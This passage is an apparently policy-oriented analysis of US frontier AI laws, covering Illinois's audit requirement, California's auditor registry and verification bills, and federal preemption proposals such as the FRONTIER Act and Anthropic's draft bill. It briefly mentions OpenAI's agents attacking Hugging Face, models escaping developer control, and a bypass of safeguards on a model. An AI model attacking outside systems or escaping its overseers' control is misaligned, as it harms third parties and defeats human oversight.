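Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add special filters if the model scores above 90%. The newest model scores 85%, and the company releases it without the filters. Biologists may consider that reckless, but the auditor would find that the company complied, because it ran the test and applied its own threshold. If the model had scored 95% and the company had still released it without the filters, the auditor would have had to report a deviation.

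One of the ten topics is how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model. Here too, the auditor only has to check that the company carried out the review it described. Assessing internal controls requires more judgement, because an auditor can hardly assess them in detail without asking whether they work. But the controls' main purpose is to make employees follow the company's own rules.

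The law firm Cooley expects more from these audits, including verification of the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards. Auditors must follow best practices, which may come to include such checks. But the text doesn't require them, and a company that wanted a narrow audit could look for a firm that offered one.

Read literally, "this Section" also excludes duties elsewhere in the act, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), however, describes the audit as covering the act's requirements in general. The difference matters because outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident that a company has failed to report. Even on the narrow reading, the auditor could examine how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover both.

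A compliance audit still improves on self-reporting. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards, it had to rely largely on what OpenAI had published. An auditor could have read the internal test results, but might have arrived months after the release and would have had to interpret the same ambiguous promise. Audits may also give companies more reason to write vague frameworks.

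### What Illinois borrowed

Illinois legislators built SB 315 from the two existing laws. They took New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, developer registration and higher penalty for repeat violations, and California's whistleblower protections, choosing the stricter model each time.

They did not do so everywhere. They copied California's less demanding wording on what a framework must describe and left out the clause that lets New York's DIGIT office consider additional reporting requirements.

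California, New York and Illinois can all accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own, but Illinois can do so only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits. The Illinois act also sets a legal ceiling on local government by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot add its own rules.

The earlier laws probably made SB 315 easier to pass. DLA Piper (2026) finds that, apart from the audits, the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, and Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments before 2028. Legislators had a tested text, and companies already had staff working on most of the duties. This fits the floor account, in which a weak law makes the next law easier to pass.

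### How strong the evidence from Illinois is

The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). The Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Consumer Technology Association asked legislators to wait, and NetChoice and the CCIA later asked Pritzker to veto it. Levi and colleagues point out that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law that regulates AI developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Pritzker defended the act by saying the federal government was "unwilling to step in".

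Illinois's SB 315 is the clearest evidence so far that the first laws set a floor, because it keeps the definitions and duties in California's SB 53 and adds a heavier duty, audits. But Illinois was a fairly easy test because it had no earlier frontier AI law of its own.

Illinois's law went further on audits than the laws California and New York enacted, but it only matched what legislators in those states had already proposed.

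### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. The law covers audits of any kind of AI system, not only frontier models.

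To register, an auditor supplies information such as its certifications, the California laws it audits under and the standards it applies. Registration does not require an examination. Registered auditors must follow rules of conduct, and the agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not audit its own work, such as a safety process that it helped the company design.
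- It may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while it is under way.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets them start the day after their part in the audit ends. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's independence rules instead.

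The auditor gives its report to the company. Unlike the Illinois act, AB 1405 does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the state.

### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for choosing these organizations and explain how to apply. Applicants must disclose the tests and methods they plan to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Designated organizations must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and any changes in their funding.

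SB 813 comes closer than Illinois's audits to assessing whether a model is safe. An Illinois auditor could stop after finding that a company had applied its own 90% threshold correctly, while an independent verification organization under SB 813 could go on to ask whether a model that scores 85% is too dangerous to release.

But SB 813 states that no one has to hire such an organization, or undergo an audit, to develop or operate a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 doesn't require audits either; it regulates only those that another law requires or that a company chooses to commission.

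SB 53 does not require an audit, so a frontier developer could comply with all three California laws in 2029 without hiring an auditor. The first customers of the registered auditors may instead be chatbot companies, which need child safety audits under SB 1119.

California's legislators had a reason to start with auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter from four business groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common procedures or professional rules. Committee staff concluded that these gaps, rather than a lack of interest in audits, were the main obstacle to requiring them.

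Once the registry and the verification organizations are running, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to carry out audits. Legislators could then add an audit duty to SB 53 with a fairly short bill. But the two laws don't commit them to doing so, and until legislators add that duty, California will have rules for auditors but no guarantee that one will examine a frontier developer.

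Illinois requires audits first, starting a year before California has to open its auditor registry. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors initially. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developers.

### The standards that SB 813 lost

SB 813 began in 2025 as a very different bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Its first version would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI models as safe. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

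This was a partial shield against lawsuits, like the one in Illinois's failed SB 3444, but it depended on an outside body's certificate rather than the company's own protocol. The final law contains no such presumption. A court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

By June 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with existing law, while the "advanced safety standards" would have covered whether a company's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given the system's purpose and the possible harm. The advanced standards would have been voluntary, but they would have given California an official description of adequate AI safety.

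The legislature removed the commission and both sets of standards before passing the bill on 30 August. The agency will instead consider standards that other bodies have published. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* describes the law as creating the commission, but only the earlier version of the bill did so.

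The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to write standards for fields as different as healthcare and finance. It also feared that voluntary standards would become unofficial rules. TechNet argued that a California definition of what counts as going beyond compliance would add to the patchwork of state laws.

TechNet also said that California was already negotiating audit requirements in two other bills about companion chatbots. This was a version of the "already regulated" argument, but it did not rely on SB 53. The loss of the standards is therefore good evidence that legislators hesitate to define adequate safety, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 made them hesitate.

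The weaker bill also won more support in the Senate, which had passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and approved the final one 37 to 0. The Assembly vote was 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

### Industry positions on the California laws

Gizmodo reported that Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in August and that OpenAI announced its support hours before Newsom signed them. OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

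The two companies gave up very little by supporting these laws, since neither law requires a frontier developer to do anything new. Their support for Illinois's SB 315 is more informative because both companies will have to pay for audits under it and publish the results, including any failures.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents enterprise software companies, opposed both California bills. According to Xinhua, the group complained that California would create its own system of AI audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment regulation further. Many of those companies don't train frontier models, but AB 1405 could affect them because it covers audits of any AI system.

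The alliance had opposed an earlier version of the bill in a letter of 14 August 2025, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. A Senate committee held the bill back two weeks later (FastDemocracy, *AB 1405*, 2025), and it passed the following year.

The business groups argued that legislators should not require audits before auditors had professional rules, but some of them then opposed bills that would provide such rules. These positions are consistent if the groups would accept rules from national or international bodies. But those bodies may take years to write them, and companies would face no state audit in the meantime.

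### Bills that failed or are still pending

Counting only enacted laws would make the states look more ambitious than they have been. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI systems, although legislators had tried repeatedly. They had removed audit requirements from SB 53; from SB 243, the 2025 law on companion chatbots; and from SB 503, a bill on biased AI in healthcare. In September, SB 1119 became the state's first law requiring such audits, but they concern children's safety, not catastrophic risk.

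Other states have considered verification too. In its letter, TechNet cited an Ohio bill on independent verification organizations, HB 628, and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 as examples of a growing patchwork. The two measures suggest that legislators outside the three states with frontier AI laws are more interested in checking companies than in setting limits for them.

The most direct attempt to set standards is State Senator Andrew Gounardes's S. 10456 in New York, which would require DIGIT to adopt minimum standards for companies' frameworks. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so he will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass by then. Governor Hochul has not yet published a bill on the kill switches she has suggested.

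California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has promised a package of AI bills for 2027, which would go to a new governor because Newsom leaves office in January. Governors blocked the strictest provisions of the earlier bills, so the change of governor matters at least as much as the legislature's views.

### Checking promises and setting standards

The Illinois audit checks whether a frontier AI developer follows its own safety commitments, so it can't catch a developer that committed to too little. Similarly, a food inspector who checks only whether a restaurant follows its own cleaning schedule can't catch one that schedules cleaning once a month. No state has yet set a fixed safety limit for frontier AI, comparable to a legal maximum temperature for a restaurant's refrigerators.

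| Power or duty in the state's AI laws | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | | | |
| Yearly independent audit of frontier developers | No | No | From 2028 |
| Public registry of AI auditors | From 2029 | No | No |
| **Substance** | | | |
| Minimum standards for the safeguards in a framework | No | Proposed | No |
| Specific safety tests before release | No | No | No |
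| Licence that the state can refuse on safety grounds | No | No | No |
| Power for an official to block or withdraw a dangerous model | No | No | No |

New York's and Illinois's registration requirements come closest to licensing, but neither state can refuse to register a company for having a dangerous model.

Verification could still lead to rules on safety itself. If the published Illinois audits showed that one company stops at a far lower level of risk than its rivals, legislators could use the stricter threshold as a model. Under SB 813, a jury could also consider an audit against a recognised standard when deciding whether a developer had been careless, and a poor result might help the victim.

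Audits could also make stricter rules harder to pass. A company with a favourable report on an undemanding framework could tell legislators that independent experts had examined the company and found no problem. Most voters would not know that the experts had never judged the framework itself.

Some developers now ask for more than any state requires. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and a power to block dangerous releases in a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes. The tests would cover risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

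Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give independent evaluators access to a company's most capable models and have them publish whether they agree with its risk assessment. Neither SB 315 nor the California laws require such an audit of adequacy. If a political ceiling keeps laws just short of requiring one, Anthropic's public position does not explain it.

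## Federal bills that would override state law

Three federal proposals from 2026 would replace laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act with national rules and stop states from adding to them. Congress has passed none of them. All three provide for outside evaluators, which neither California nor New York requires, so a federal law might be stricter than SB 53 and still be a ceiling for the states.

### How a floor becomes a legal ceiling

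Under the US Constitution, valid federal laws override conflicting state laws, but Congress decides how much states may still regulate. Congress set the national minimum wage as a floor, so states may require employers to pay more. It can also forbid states from regulating a subject, in which case a stricter state law has no effect.

If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from exceeding it, California's floor would become a legal ceiling for every state. Developers nationwide would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including in the many states that now require nothing. But New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois could no longer require audits.

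President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and used federal broadband grants to pressure states that had such laws. But an executive order instructs federal officials and can't cancel a state law. A court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. A federal agency can override one by regulation, but only if Congress has given the agency that power.

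A leaked November draft of Trump's executive order on AI, described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, would have had the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The draft called California's SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and dismissed its premise as speculation. The FCC's authority over AI developers is doubtful because Congress created the agency to regulate communications.

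Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the FCC's efforts, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The order did not stop New York or Illinois from enacting their frontier AI laws.

An act of Congress preempting state law would remove most of these doubts, but the administration failed twice in 2025 to get such a provision passed. In the second attempt, congressional Republicans tried to add a preemption clause to the annual defence bill at the last minute (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*).

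### The three texts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Like SB 53, it would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

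Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The same two representatives introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

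Anthropic wrote the third text and showed it privately to congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Anthropic's draft (published in October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Laws on developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside verification and incident reporting | Much the same subjects, plus state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
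| Duration | Three years | Until Congress changes the law | Until Congress changes the law |
| Audits | Auditing standards and independent verification | Yearly compliance audits; assessments of adequacy for the very largest developers | Periodic evaluations of developers and their models |
| Evaluators | Independent verification organizations | Licence from the Commerce Department for those who judge adequacy | Registration with the Commerce Department, but no licence |
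| Main means of enforcement | Penalties of up to $1 million a day | Daily penalties, and emergency orders to suspend a model | A court order, if the Commerce Department can persuade a judge to block a model |
| Who could make the rules stricter | Congress; states after three years | Congress; the Commerce Department in part | Congress |

The June draft had a mixed reception. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI refused to support the draft because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called federal preemption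 a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its basic structure from California's law, its 72-hour reporting deadline and registration scheme from New York's, and much of its audit clause from Illinois's.

The bill would also fix several weaknesses in those laws. It would treat the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, would almost certainly have qualified.

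A large developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would include many start-ups that SB 53 exempts from its heaviest duties, but not those without revenue. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If these minimums were demanding, a company could no longer comply by following a weak framework of its own. The clause that requires developers to publish and follow a framework doesn't mention the minimums, which leaves some doubt, but the sponsors' summary says that frameworks must conform to them.

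Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, only have to check whether a company follows its own framework.

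The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praises it for having auditors check compliance and specialists judge adequacy. It also likes that the bill does not write detailed technical standards into law.

But the evaluator's opinion has limited force. The company must respond to recommended fixes within 14 days, but the bill does not clearly require it to make them. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A company with inadequate safeguards could therefore keep its model on the market if the model posed no such risk.

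The secretary could order a developer to suspend a model's development, release or internal use to address an imminent danger. A first order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days, though it could lapse sooner if the company requested a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. No state has given an official this power over frontier models.

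The bill is weaker than SB 53 in a few respects. Its ban on false statements covers only the reports that accompany new models, and only statements the developer knows are inaccurate. California's ban extends to misleading blog posts and interviews. The bill also has no whistleblower protections.

### Is a stricter federal law still a ceiling?

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". His argument also applies to the FRONTIER Act, even though that bill is stricter than SB 53 overall, because any law that states may not exceed is a legal ceiling.

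How strict a federal ceiling is still matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, California would get faster incident reports than it does now, and New York's current deadline would become a federal requirement. The states could not later shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

The bill would preempt state rules for AI developers only on disclosure, outside verification and incident reporting, so states might keep more freedom to regulate than the debate suggests. The table shows how the preemption clause would probably apply, though no court has interpreted it.

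| State measure | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a framework | Displaced by the federal duty |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Displaced by federal audits |
| A new 24-hour deadline for incident reports | Barred |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably still valid |
| A mandatory kill switch | Probably allowed |
| A ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Probably allowed |
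| California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI | Allowed, because the law is generally applicable |
| Child safety audits of chatbots | Allowed, because the bill exempts laws protecting minors |

If this reading is right, Congress would, oddly, stop states from improving their transparency laws but leave them free to pass the substantive mandates that Newsom and Hochul rejected. Developers would certainly contest this reading. They could argue that a state ban on dangerous models conflicts with the federal system for suspending them, and a court might agree.

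The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could therefore argue that SB 53's duties are not new, though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

The preemption clause could also leave a gap in enforcement. It has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the clause took effect on enactment, states could not enforce their own framework duties during that year, and companies would not yet have to meet the federal ones.

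A more lasting gap, which only Congress could close, concerns smaller models. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If a start-up lost control of a model trained with half the threshold computing power, the federal law would not require a report. States could not require one either, because the ban on state incident-reporting rules covers any AI model.

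Supporters of preemption can point to real advantages over the current patchwork of state laws. A national law would protect people in the 47 states without a frontier AI law and give companies one set of rules. The Commerce Department could also tighten the minimum requirements without waiting for legislators, which California's agencies cannot do.

But the federal agency could also leave its rules weak. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who sets the minimums, and a president opposed to regulation could choose a secretary who wanted them as light as possible. At present, California or New York could respond with stricter disclosure rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could only help enforce the federal rules, through state attorneys general who could receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties.

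The bill's history is a good argument against permanent preemption. If Congress had copied SB 53 in 2025 and barred states from going further, Illinois could not have required audits, and the FRONTIER Act's drafters would have had no state audit law to borrow from. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories for different approaches to frontier AI, although only the more modest bills, which mirrored industry practice, had become law by June 2026. Permanent preemption would end this experimentation after three state laws.

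An expiry date would reduce this problem. A bill with the FRONTIER Act's requirements and the June draft's three-year limit would raise standards nationally and let states act again after three years if federal officials had done too little. Companies would probably dislike the uncertainty, and Congress could renew the ban.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft is much closer to the ceiling that critics of SB 53 feared. It would override the state laws without giving any agency the power to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.

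Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that this wording mirrors California's laws. California's legislators used it mainly to decide what companies must disclose, while Anthropic's draft would use it to limit when the government may act.

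Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case to have a model suspended, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. If an evaluator discovered that a model already in use could help amateurs make a biological weapon, both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The secretary could then suspend the model the same day under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft the department would first have to convince a judge, and the model might still be available in the meantime.

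Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected the main criticisms:

- Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Calvin also argued that, by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, the bill would probably make such orders harder to obtain than they are today.
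- Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would need no licence. He expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
- Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time".
- The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about its ability to enforce rules against everyone.

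Hashim added that the bill could prevent stronger regulation at a time when legislators were unusually willing to act. The bill would then put a ceiling on what Congress was likely to pass, as well as on what states could legally require.

Purser's criticism matters most for the states. The FRONTIER Act would at least let federal officials raise some requirements as models improved. Anthropic's draft would leave a law written for the models of 2026 in place until Congress passed another, and no state could fill the gap in the meantime.

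Anthropic had some reason to distrust federal officials. In June 2026, people in the Trump administration learned of a way around some of the safeguards on its Fable model and demanded that the company withdraw the model. When Anthropic did not, the government imposed export controls that barred non-US persons from using Fable and another model, Mythos. The company could not check which users were US persons, so it had to take both models down worldwide, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. After this, Anthropic would naturally want a judge to review any later order.

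The FRONTIER Act addresses the same concern without requiring a court to act first. If the developer requested a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there. Orders would expire, and a court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft gives companies more protection, because the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

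The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public requests. In June, Anthropic called for the government to have a power to block dangerous models, one that went beyond both current law and the proposals then before Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represented those proposals. Anthropic could say that a right to petition a court is a new power, but Calvin's point about existing law suggests that the draft might weaken the government's position overall. This mismatch between public and private requests counts against Anthropic's sincerity, though the draft is only one document.

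Hashim, who criticized the draft, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: companies' security measures, failures to contain a model, and the risks of AI that automates AI research. The last two matter especially after the incidents of 2026, and SB 53 addresses them only through companies' own frameworks and reports.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft bill is less than a company's ideal, but argued that by circulating this one, Anthropic had shown it would accept a compromise he considered unacceptable.

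No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November that proposed five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. The next day, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met with a chilly reception outside the company.

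### Prospects in the new Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. The bill will expire if it has not passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

Many Democrats reject the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Several of them have offered alternatives. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs described a bill that would create a standard-setting federal agency and an "emergency switch" for the government to shut down models. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that the government and independent experts constantly oversee frontier models. Her plan doesn't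 mention preemption. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence.

Trahan plans to pursue two bills of her own, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). One would require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and the other would clarify that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems act harmfully. The House Democrats' AI commission has promised party leaders a framework by the end of 2026.

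If Congress passed one of these plans without preempting state law, the plan would set a floor for state regulation. The federal standard would be stricter than California's and New York's current laws, and both states could add to it.

The large developers also want national rules, though of different kinds. In September 2026, when OpenAI backed California's new auditor laws, it asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. Such requirements could cover a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to fall under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed a US-led international body to certify countries, companies and safety standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis suggested an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision that would begin with voluntary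 reviews. Any of these could be a floor or a ceiling, depending on whether states could add to it.

President Trump remains the main obstacle to a federal law. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Democrats therefore need Republican votes, and many Republicans want preemption of state laws in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got "serious about preemption of state AI frontier model regulation".

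A ceiling is therefore more likely in a bill that can pass than in the bills Democrats have announced. A deal would probably trade stricter federal duties for limits on state laws, as the FRONTIER Act does, and those limits could outlast the political conditions that made the duties possible. If the parties fail to agree, states can still pass stricter laws, but people in states that don't will have no equivalent protection.

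Some Republicans have moved closer to the Democrats on dangerous models. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", and he partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act. In a Reuters poll published that month, most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough.

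Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He also suggested that Democrats could add AI rules to one of the bills that Congress must pass each year. Republicans tried to pass preemption the same way in 2025.
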